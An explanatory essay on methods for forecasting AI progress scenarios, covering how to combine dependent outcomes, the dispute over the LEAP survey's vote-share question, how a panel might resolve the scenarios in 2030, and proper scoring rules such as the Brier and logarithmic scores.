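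To choose a number within the range, the computer needs a rule for how likely C is once both A and B have happened. One common rule multiplies their effects on the odds of C. A raises C from 20% to 35%, B raises it from 20% to 40%, and the rule gives 59% for both together. The correct figure is 52%. The rule's figure is too high because it counts A and B as separate evidence for C, even though both are largely evidence of the same fast world. With this rule, the estimated probability of all three outcomes is between 10.2% and 11.1%, depending on which outcome the computer determines last.

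The error is small with three outcomes, but it comes from the program's rule, not from the experts' beliefs. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out which sets of probabilities are admissible and expressed misgivings about practice at the time. They also derived bounds on the joint probability of several events, which they suggested could replace the random simulation.

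More recent work also uses bounds. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* treats each expert statement as a constraint on the probabilities of all possible scenarios, and a computer then finds the lowest and highest levels of risk that satisfy every constraint. The paper's example is a nuclear waste repository, where a regulator may care most about the upper bound. *A probabilistic cross‐impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2024) also accepts many kinds of probabilistic statement, and uses optimisation to derive a probability for each scenario. The paper applies this method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces. Experts can skip questions they have no opinion on, which seems a clear improvement on requiring 90 answers.

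Some variants don't use probabilities. In *cross-impact balance analysis*, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, analysts instead rate how strongly each possible state of one factor promotes or inhibits each state of the others. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify possible stable futures. This helps analysts decide which scenarios to write, but an internally consistent future may still be very unlikely.

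### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. For each item, experts provide a table of probabilities covering every combination of its direct causes. The example of the fast and slow worlds is a small network, with arrows from the speed of progress to A, B and C. The forecaster supplied seven probabilities, one for the fast world and two for each outcome (one in each world).

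That is no fewer than a complete list of combinations would need, but the method needs far fewer when there are more outcomes. With ten outcomes and the same two-speed cause, experts give 21 numbers instead of 1,023. FRI's five areas would also need 21. Each area has three possible levels, but experts only need to give probabilities for two of them in each of the two worlds, because the third follows from those.

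Experts need fewer numbers because they leave out arrows, but each missing arrow is an assumption about how outcomes are related. The forecaster's network has no arrow from A to B, which implies that once she knows progress is fast, learning that AI can do long software jobs gives her no further reason to expect AI-run laboratories. If she thinks AI will write the laboratories' control software, she should add the arrow and estimate how likely B is with and without A in each world.

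Suppose A makes B 20 percentage points more likely in both worlds. B's probability could then be 78% with A and 58% without it in the fast world, and 30% with A and 10% without it in the slow world. The marginal probabilities stay the same, but the probability of all three outcomes rises from 9.75% to 10.3%, a much smaller increase than the shared cause produced.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but better AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. The usual solution is to divide time into periods, so that AI in 2027 affects research in 2028, which affects AI in 2029. Each period needs its own set of probabilities unless the experts assume that the relationships stay the same over time.

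### Simulation from a model

Analysts can also describe how shared causes produce the outcomes, then have a computer simulate many possible futures. In the simplest version, each run first picks a world, choosing the fast one a quarter of the time, and then draws A, B and C using that world's probabilities. Out of 10,000 runs, about 975 (9.75%) will contain all three, with a random error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. More runs reduce this error, but they can't correct a bad estimate of how likely the fast world is.

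A simulation is most useful when the causes are amounts, and more of one can make up for less of another. For example, an analyst could draw a growth rate for computing power and another for the efficiency of algorithms, and have A happen whenever the two together are large enough. Experts would have to give a range for each cause and say how the causes are linked, and someone would have to justify the equation that turns them into outcomes.

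*Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* (Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki, 2025) proposes a simpler model. It places each uncertainty on a continuous scale, where 0 is the expected outcome and −2 and 2 are extremes, and assumes that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The correlation between each pair of uncertainties, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely they move together, comes from experts or past data.

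The forecaster could apply this by counting A as happening when its variable falls in the top 40% of its distribution, B when its variable falls in the top 30%, and C when its variable falls in the top 20%. The probability that all three happen is 2.4% if every correlation is 0 and 20% if every correlation is 1. A correlation of 0.5 for each pair gives about 9%, close to the result from the fast and slow worlds.

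Aalto and colleagues wanted to avoid dividing each uncertainty into levels, which they consider fairly arbitrary. Using more levels makes each combination less probable, so a scenario's probability means little unless you know how many scenarios there are. Their approach also lets analysts check the assumed distribution against actual outcomes, if they make enough forecasts and wait long enough. But a single correlation between each pair of outcomes only crudely describes outcomes that are loosely linked until one breakthrough drives them all.

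For ten yes-or-no outcomes, the methods make very different demands on experts:

| Method | Judgements needed | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, for one combination | 10 | Imagining a world in which up to nine outcomes have already happened |
| Cross-impact analysis | 100 | Keeping 90 answers about pairs consistent |
| Bayesian network with one two-state cause | 21 | Deciding which links to leave out |
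| Correlated normal variables | 55 | Expressing a belief about a link as a correlation |

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the chain rule to a long combination in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 entry in an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under the contest's demanding definition, AGI must be able to do nearly all human work at or below the cost of a human worker, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean less than $25 an hour. They identified ten necessary events and estimated the probability of each, assuming AI was otherwise on course.

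| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| We invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
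| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the forecasts gives 0.4%, even though none of them looks extreme except perhaps the 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that almost any framework with ten factors will produce a low number, and discussed whether their framework was fair.

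Critics of such chains often refer to the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that people revise the probabilities of later steps too little when they assume the earlier ones succeeded, and that they overlook other ways to reach the goal. He also thought that people prefer moderate probabilities, so that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A forecaster who gives no step more than 80% will give a ten-step chain at most 11%.

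Small errors in the individual forecasts also compound. Suppose each of the ten forecasts was too low by a third of its distance from 100%, so that a 60% forecast should have been 73% and a 70% forecast should have been 80%. The corrected product would be 4.9%, about twelve times the original.

Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics would work, and Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He agreed that people struggle to imagine a surprising series of successes and revise their beliefs enough, but argued that listing the steps counters the tendency to overlook what could go wrong. His best example was sales, where companies estimate how many potential customers will pass each stage before buying. But companies can measure those stages using past customers, while forecasters have no record of past transitions to transformative AI.

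Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had taken dependence into account. When a reader objected that cheap AI and large-scale chip production go together, they agreed that the factors were "massively correlated". Their 46% estimate for chips and power was already conditional on a world on the way to transformative AI, and their forecast would have been much lower without that condition. They also expected war and regulation to be more likely in such a world, so some of the dependence worked in the opposite direction.

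It is harder to judge whether they adjusted enough. One commenter pointed out that much of their estimate for war concerned Taiwan, where chip production is concentrated. But the war step comes after the world has massively expanded chip production, when Taiwan might matter far less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and said their estimate of the risk might be too high.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected to the list of steps itself. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. If the numbers are independent, all five are above average with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%. But their sum is above average half the time, because a large number can make up for a small one.

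He thought the requirements for AI could compensate for each other in the same way. For example, very capable AI could do physical work with existing robot bodies, while weaker AI would need far better ones. How many chips the world needs also depends on how efficient the algorithms are.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities. Christiano answered that this didn't help. In his example, each of the five numbers has a 50% probability of being above average even if the other four are, so 3% is the correct probability that all five are, but that isn't the probability anyone wanted to know. This seems to me the strongest objection to the paper, and a simulation in which good algorithms reduce the need for chips would address it directly.

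He also complained that he couldn't tell what some of the probabilities referred to. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for his own numbers, he said the steps weren't defined well enough for him to give any. To him, the third step, running costs below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work, seemed to imply the conclusion by itself. He saw war as lengthening the timeline, and said it would make sense to list things that shorten it too.

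The reply on war was that 70% is the probability that no war delays transformative AI beyond 2043, not the probability of peace, and that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected transformative AI, if it met the deadline at all, to arrive close to it, so even a short delay could push it past 2043.

The commenter who had raised Taiwan also tried adding events that speed AI up: an international race, scientific breakthroughs made by expensive early AGI, and a surge of investment. He gave each a 5% probability of putting an off-course world back on course, which makes the probability of at least one about 14%. The first five steps give about a 1% probability of being on course, and the last five give a 38% probability of staying there. The total is then:

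0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

This is more than 30 times the original estimate. The 5% figures are guesses, and they may be too high if most off-course worlds would miss the deadline by decades. But even 1% for each event would give a total of about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose paper has "<1%" in its title, conceded in reply that they hadn't explicitly assigned probability to such events, and that doing so is very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

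*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding alternative routes can lead to the opposite mistake. If ten routes to an event are independent and each has a 10% probability, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough and succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. The effect is smaller in the three-outcome example, where the shared cause makes all three outcomes four times as likely to happen together but lowers the probability that at least one happens from 66.4% to 55%.

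## Deciding which scenario happened

At the end of 2030, someone has to look at the state of AI and apply the matching rule, which defines what counts as a match. Forecasters call this step *resolution*. Many of the facts in a scenario don't appear in official statistics. The organisers can set a measurable threshold for every element, add up points, or ask a panel of experts to decide.

### Thresholds, points and panels

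In FRI's slow scenario, household robots load dishwashers in "some modern homes" with occasional human guidance. Two people could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it qualifies. Karger and colleagues wrote a stricter version for a separate question. It requires a single robot that is on sale, succeeds in more than 99% of attempts, and matches the median person on at least four of five chores: the dishwasher, laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming. A laboratory could test most of these requirements.

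Thresholds provide this clarity but cover fewer outcomes. A robot doesn't qualify if it does only three of the five chores, even perfectly, or if it does all five in 98% of attempts. The writer also needs a similar definition for every other element, and a novel of Pulitzer standard is hard to define this way.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to judge if the test changes. LEAP asked panelists how well AI would score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Murphy and colleagues specified that if Epoch alters the problems, FRI will commission a test on the original version from April 2025, and if that proves impossible, it will consult at least three outside experts. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has since described an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Under FRI's rule, the test would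 therefore use the version that contains the errors, where a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

A points rule covers more futures. It adds up the levels that the areas reach, again scored 0 for slow, 1 for moderate and 2 for rapid. The writer has to publish cut-offs as well as weights. With five equally weighted areas, the total runs from 0 to 10, and two reasonable sets of cut-offs classify the 243 possible combinations very differently:

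| Rule | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 is slow, 4–6 moderate, 7–10 rapid | 51 | 141 | 51 |
| Round the average to the nearest level | 21 | 201 | 21 |

The combinations aren't equally likely, so these counts aren't probabilities. But a world with two areas at the rapid level and three at the moderate level scores 7, which is rapid under the first rule and moderate under the second, so forecasters need to know the cut-offs before they answer.

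Karger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, according to which would have the biggest economic impact if it advanced alone. FRI could publish the averages and use them as weights in 2030. The averages would measure economic importance, though, while FRI's scenarios concern the general level of AI's abilities. Someone would still have to decide which level each area had reached.

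FRI chose *panel resolution*, in which a group of experts decides by judgement or vote. The panel it described for the December 2030 vote was 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. If the mix has changed a lot by then, or the panel no longer exists, FRI will recruit a new one in those proportions.

Some of LEAP's factual questions also use experts, but for a narrower task. If AI helps to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, five mathematicians will vote on whether the AI's contribution was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. Those voting on which scenario happened have no such criteria.

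A panel can classify any future, but no fact can overturn its decision. Some voters will also have forecast the vote five years earlier, which gives them a reason to believe that the scenario they predicted happened. One vote among 300 hardly affects anyone's score, so self-justification is probably a bigger danger than deliberate cheating.

If the vote is split, with 45% choosing moderate and 40% choosing rapid, the organisers must also decide whether to record those shares or declare moderate the winner. A few panelists changing their minds can change the winner but barely affects the shares. FRI asked panelists to forecast the shares, but its report at first described their answers as something else.

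### A share of the vote, or a probability?

FRI's report, released on 10 November 2025, presented the average predicted shares as probabilities, giving rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Bouchard, whose main objection was about anchoring, pointed out this mismatch as a separate problem within days.

She compared it to forecasting an election. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, and you can't tell which from the vote share alone. She also gave the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. In almost any realistic future, the answer is close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not would apparently have to answer 100%, and someone who thinks it slightly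 less likely would have to answer 0%, though neither number is the person's probability of an eruption.

Murphy at first maintained that FRI could present the answers as probabilities of the best match. The question used intersubjective resolution, in which a group's judgement stands in for a fact that nobody can check directly. Bouchard replied with another example, in which someone sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological explosion by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. Bouchard asked whether that person should predict that 100% of the panel will choose "rapid", or 51%.

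The pseudonymous forum writer titotal took up the argument with FRI and explained it in December 2025 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The post separates three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" more often than the other options?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

FRI's survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

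In titotal's example, a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% probability. For the second question, she also needs a view of the panel's reliability. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress isn't. Her answer should be:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%

This is well above 23% because 77% of futures don't have rapid progress, and the panel can wrongly choose "rapid" in any of them. This can happen even if the panel isn't biased towards "rapid". If it has a 10% chance of error in either case, the probability that it chooses "rapid" is still 28.4%.

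The third question replaces the panel's chance of choosing "rapid" with a share of its members. Suppose 90% of panelists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will if it isn't. The *expected share*, which averages the two possibilities by their probabilities, is again 36.1%. But the *median share* is 20%, because the forecaster gives that result a probability of 77%. (The post illustrates this with head counts for a panel of 57 that don't quite agree with one another, so the figures here come directly from the percentages.)

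Which number she should report depends on how FRI scores it. One method squares the difference between the forecast and the actual share, which punishes large misses heavily. Another uses the absolute difference, so a miss of 40 points costs exactly twice as much as a miss of 20. The table shows the average penalty she should expect for three possible answers, measured in percentage points:

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
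|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36.1% | 868 | 24.8 |

The best possible answer is 36.1% under squared error and 20% under absolute error, and neither matches her actual belief about rapid progress, which is 23%.

This also resolves Bouchard's puzzle. Someone who sees a 51% chance of a technological explosion should answer 100% if FRI uses absolute error, as the volcano example suggested, but 51% if it uses squared error. According to titotal, FRI uses squared error, so Murphy's reading is correct only if forecasters expect the panel to be unanimous and right.

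Running the calculation backwards shows how little the published 23% reveals about rapid progress. If the average expert answered the question exactly as asked, and expected 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, then her probability p has to satisfy:

0.90 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p) = 0.23

This gives p = 4%. If she expected only 10% of panelists to choose "rapid" by mistake, p would be 16%, and with a perfect panel it would be 23%. FRI didn't ask experts what they expected of the panel, so we can't tell from their answers which case applies.

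It is also doubtful that many respondents did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate, and the scoring methods that FRI might use were explained in a separate tab. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part, admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He largely withdrew his earlier claim to Bouchard that the results should change her mind. If a superforecaster and FRI's own report could confuse the three questions, some other respondents probably did too, in which case the results mix answers to different questions.

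### FRI's correction and its defence

By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected the report and its public announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording accurately describes the question, but respondents may have understood the question differently.

FRI offered titotal three defences. The first was that it wanted to measure the experts' accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, so a direct question about rapid progress would have no agreed answer to score against. titotal accepted this as a reason to include some questions that FRI can score, but pointed out that the survey also includes questions FRI will never score, such as the one on AI's effect on society by 2040.

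The second defence was that a panel is more trustworthy than any one expert. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, gave the example of Bob, who will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict what his peers will say separates his opinion from theirs, and FRI can reward him for an accurate prediction. titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. If Bob answers 50%, he may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and that the panel will recognise it if it does. Or he may have a firm view of AI and think that the panel votes at random.

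Finally, Karger said that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the error had no large effect on them. titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid. But only a handful of the report's 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and FRI's introductory post had cited this one twice. Readers who want to know whether experts expect dramatic change by 2030 will look for this number.

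A commenter suggested another defence, that people may answer more honestly about their peers than about themselves. Researchers use such third-person questions when respondents might hide an embarrassing opinion. These questions could help when an expert's employer has a public position on AI, but only if respondents understand them.

titotal proposed replacing the question with three:

- **A:** What probability do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
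- **B:** How likely is each scenario to be the panel's most common choice?
- **C:** If progress is rapid by your own estimation, what share of the panel will agree with you? (The survey would repeat this for the other scenarios.)

Question A gives readers the number they want, and the other two let FRI reward accuracy. In the earlier example, the forecaster would report 23% for A and 36.1% for B, and readers could see that she distrusts the panel. The main difficulty is that FRI could score C only by asking each forecaster in 2030 which scenario she thinks occurred, and a forecaster who had predicted poorly for one scenario could avoid the penalty by naming another. Question B doesn't have this problem, so asking only A and B would be a good compromise, and titotal accepted that FRI could drop B or C to keep the survey simple.

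Karger and colleagues had already used wording close to B. They began their survey in October 2025, before the dispute, and asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts. They also reminded respondents to consider uncertainty about both how capable AI will be and how much experts will disagree about a given level of capability.

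Results from the two surveys therefore aren't directly comparable. Someone sure that the vote will split 30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid should give the moderate scenario 48% in LEAP's question and 100% in the economists' study. Most people are less certain, but the economists' wording should still tend to raise the figure for the scenario they consider most likely.

The averages show no such increase. Economists gave the moderate scenario 47%, compared with about 49% among LEAP's experts. Perhaps many respondents in both surveys just reported how likely they thought each scenario was. They may also have expected a nearly unanimous panel, in which case the wording makes little difference. The comparison is weak evidence because the surveys reached different people at different times. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that LEAP's experts had predicted shares of about 30%, 48%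 and 22%, which may have pulled their answers towards those numbers.

### A trial resolution

The panel will have to resolve the question in 2030. To show what that will involve, the table gives early, provisional marks for six elements of the slow and moderate scenarios.

| Element | Slow level | Moderate level |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | Probably reached | Not shown |
| Freelance jobs | Likely but untested | Not shown |
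| Research | Arguably exceeded in mathematics | Open |
| Writing | Open | Open |
| Driverless cars | Matched in 2025 | Not reached in 2025 |
| Household robots | Disputed | Not shown |

**Software tasks.** The slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. The research organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. In August 2025, soon after the panel first answered the question, the best result was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If AI completes half of 16-hour tasks, it should complete more than half of eight-hour ones. By this measure, anyone who said in 2025 that AI had already reached the slow scenario's software level was wrong, but AI has probably reached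 it since.

The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs that take up to five days, or about 40 working hours. A 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks falls short of that, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The benchmark shows that AI has passed the slow level, but it can't yet establish whether AI has reached the moderate one.

**Freelance jobs.** The scenario describes jobs that clients pay freelancers to do, and METR's tasks aren't a sample of those. They cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. "Half of all jobs" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI reliably completes half of the jobs and fails at the rest, or that it has a 50% chance of completing each one. In the first case, a client could learn which jobs to give it. FRI's condition that AI be as reliable as a professional seems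 to favour the first reading, but a 50% success rate is consistent with both.

Reliability was already AI's weak point when FRI wrote the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a version of the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario in which AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but its errors make it unreliable. One panelist could judge that such an AI does freelance work, while another could judge that it helps a freelancer do it.

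**Research.** In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. AI has improved quickly at mathematics. In March 2025, o3-mini solved about 6% of the problems in FrontierMath's third tier, which require a specialist. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the fourth tier, whose problems take experts weeks or months.

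These problems have known answers, so a high score shows that AI is very good at solving difficult problems, but not how often it discovers something new. The moderate scenario also requires laboratory systems that rapidly improve solar cells or parts of fusion reactors, and a mathematics test cannot show whether such systems exist. A mathematician on the panel might reasonably think that AI has progressed beyond the slow scenario, while a chemist waits for laboratory evidence.

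**Writing.** The slow and moderate scenarios differ mainly in how much editing an AI-written novel needs. Karger and colleagues quizzed their respondents on two related findings. A review of research published up to January 2025 found no significant difference between the creative ideas of AI models and those of people. In a 2024 test, the median participant correctly identified 60% of pictures as human or AI-made, when guessing would give 50%. Both findings are about creativity, but neither measures how much editing a novel needs. A more useful test would have editors revise AI and human manuscripts without knowing which were which, and record how much rewriting each one needed.

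**Driverless cars** are the clearest element because the scenarios use an engineering standard. A Level 4 car drives itself under limited conditions, such as within a particular city, while a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere on the roads that a typical skilled driver could. Level 5 cars exist in the moderate scenario but not in the slow one. When FRI wrote the question in 2025, Waymo was the only company offering Level 4 rides in the US, with about 250,000 paid trips a week, or 0.27% of the country's ride-hailing trips.

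LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. If they reach that share within mapped cities, the single-variable forecast will be correct, but the car element will still match the slow scenario.

**Household robots.** In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard added two forecasts to the Metaculus one to show that even the slow scenario's robot was ambitious. In a survey from 2020 and 2021, experts expected that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years. Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas thought a general-purpose humanoid for household chores was about a decade away. But these are predictions, and Jonas's robot is much more capable than the slow scenario's. A panelist who has seen a robot load one dishwasher under supervision might count this element as achieved, while another might ask how many homes "some" means.

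### Where "best match" leaves room for dispute

A panelist in 2030 could face a similar mixture, with software and research past the slow level, cars still at that level, and writing and robots debatable. She would then have to decide how to score areas that fall between two descriptions. If she rounds up whenever AI has clearly passed the slow level, she might give 1 point each to software, research and creative work, and 0 to everyday assistance and robotics, for a total of 3. This is the slow scenario under the first set of cut-offs described earlier, but the moderate one if she rounds the average to the nearest level.

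Another panelist might keep each area at the slow level until AI can do everything in the moderate description. He gives every area 0 points and chooses the slow scenario. The two panelists may agree about every benchmark and use the same weights.

They may also read the descriptions differently. Bouchard suspected that some people treat the listed tasks as everything AI can do, while others treat them as examples of a much wider range. An AI that writes good songs and books holidays matches part of the slow scenario under the first reading, but under the second it must also handle hundreds of comparable tasks that FRI never mentioned. FRI introduced a third reading when its summary described slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", although the scenario includes abilities that some participants in the dispute thought AI did not yet have.

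In December 2030, FRI could ask panelists to rate each of the five areas before they choose the best overall match. The overall vote would still decide the scores, since FRI can't rewrite the question without changing what the panel forecast in 2025. The ratings would show whether panelists who chose different scenarios disagreed about what AI could do, or only about how to combine the same facts.

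## Scoring scenario forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. The number is usually a penalty, so 0 is perfect and lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A badly chosen scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% probability. Her penalty is the distance between the probability she reports and the result, which counts as 1 if progress is rapid and 0 if it isn't. If she reports 23%, her expected penalty is 0.23 × 0.77 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354. If she reports 0%, her expected penalty is 0.23, so she expects to score better by reporting 0% than by reporting what she believes.

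Squaring the distance fixes this. An honest report then has an expected penalty of 0.177, while reporting 0% still costs 0.23. In general, if she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report has no effect on q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a higher expected penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier proposed the squared penalty in 1950.

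Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a rule for yes-or-no questions that scores only whether the forecast was on the correct side of 50%. Forecasters can't expect to do better by lying under this rule, but forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same score.

Even a strictly proper rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want to minimize their expected penalty. A prize for the best score can encourage them to exaggerate instead. Someone who gives the moderate scenario 100% gets a perfect score if it happens, beating everyone who honestly reported some doubt. The winner of a large contest may therefore be someone who overstated their confidence. In their study of economists, Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by paying participants by the hour and offering prizes for the best written explanations. The economists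 had no financial reason to exaggerate, but they weren't paid for accuracy either.

### Three scores for three scenarios

For three scenarios, the *Brier score* adds up three squared differences:

Brier = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and o is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the other two. The *logarithmic score* uses only one of the probabilities:

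Logarithmic = −ln(probability given to the scenario that happened)

The *ranked probability score* takes account of the order of the scenarios by using cumulative probabilities, as *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) sets out. With three scenarios it has two terms:

Ranked = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)²

P₁ is the probability of slow progress and P₂ is the probability of slow or moderate progress. O₁ and O₂ are each 1 if the corresponding outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

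On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If progress is slow, their Brier score is (0.386 − 1)² + 0.474² + 0.140² = 0.621. Their cumulative probabilities are 38.6% and 86.0%, so their ranked score is (0.386 − 1)² + (0.860 − 1)² = 0.397. The table gives their scores for each possible result, assuming the panel's most common choice determines the result.

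| Scenario that happens | Brier | Ranked | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.621 | 0.397 | 0.952 |
| Moderate | 0.445 | 0.169 | 0.747 |
| Rapid | 1.113 | 0.889 | 1.966 |

The three columns use different scales, so a forecast's score is only meaningful next to another forecast's score in the same column. A useful baseline is the forecast of someone who knows nothing and gives each scenario a probability of one third. Her Brier score is 0.667 and her logarithmic score is 1.099 whatever happens, while her ranked score is 0.222 if progress is moderate and 0.556 otherwise. The economists' average forecast does better than hers on all three scores if progress is slow or moderate, and worse on all three if it is rapid.

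These scores are for the group's average forecast, so they overstate the accuracy of its typical member. Suppose one economist gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and the event happens. Their squared penalties are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, but their average forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25. Group averages should therefore be compared with other group averages, and individuals with other individuals.

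### Choosing a score

The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats small probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event 1% and it happens, her logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 0.1% it is 6.9, and at 0% it is infinite. On a yes-or-no question, her Brier penalty barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998 to 1. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that critics of the logarithmic score object that it has no upper limit and reacts strongly to small changes in the forecast.

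That sensitivity can also be useful. Suppose a forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 5% probability, but reports 1% or 9%. Under the Brier score, either report raises the expected penalty by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 1% raises it about 3.6 times as much as reporting 9%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) makes a similar comparison for rare events, and suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. If people will use a forecast to prepare for an unlikely but disruptive future, the logarithmic score seems the better choice, perhaps with a minimum probability of 1% per scenario to prevent infinite penalties.

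Practice varies. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores do not reflect how close a forecast came to the correct scenario. Suppose two forecasters both give rapid progress 10%. The first gives 60% to slow and 30% to moderate, and the second gives 30% to slow and 60% to moderate. If progress turns out to be rapid, both have a Brier score of 1.26 and a logarithmic score of 2.30. The second has the better ranked probability score, 0.90 against 1.17, because she gave more probability to moderate progress, the scenario next to the correct one.

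A scoring rule should take the order of the scenarios into account when they are steps along one scale and a near miss is more useful than a wide one. For example, a government that prepared for moderate progress would probably cope with rapid progress better than one that prepared for slow progress.

The ranked score is still sensitive to disputed results. If a few votes move a borderline world from moderate to rapid, the economists' ranked score rises by 0.72 and their Brier score by 0.67.

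A score shouldn't depend on the order of the scenarios when they differ in kind. Two of the OECD paper's variants are "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", and neither is more advanced than the other. The four cells of a two-factor grid have no single order either.

### Scoring combinations of outcomes

Scoring outcomes one at a time ignores the dependence between them. In the earlier example, two forecasters both give 40% to A (long software jobs), 30% to B (AI-run laboratories) and 20% to C (housework robots). One treats the outcomes as independent, while the other thinks they share a cause. Because their marginal probabilities are the same, they get the same scores on A, B and C whatever happens.

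To tell the forecasters apart, the organisers have to score the probability each gave to the whole combination. The table shows three of the eight possible results.

| What happens | Independent: probability | Independent: log score | Shared cause: probability | Shared cause: log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.4% | 3.73 | 9.75% | 2.33 |
| None | 33.6% | 1.09 | 45% | 0.80 |
| Only A | 22.4% | 1.50 | 17% | 1.77 |

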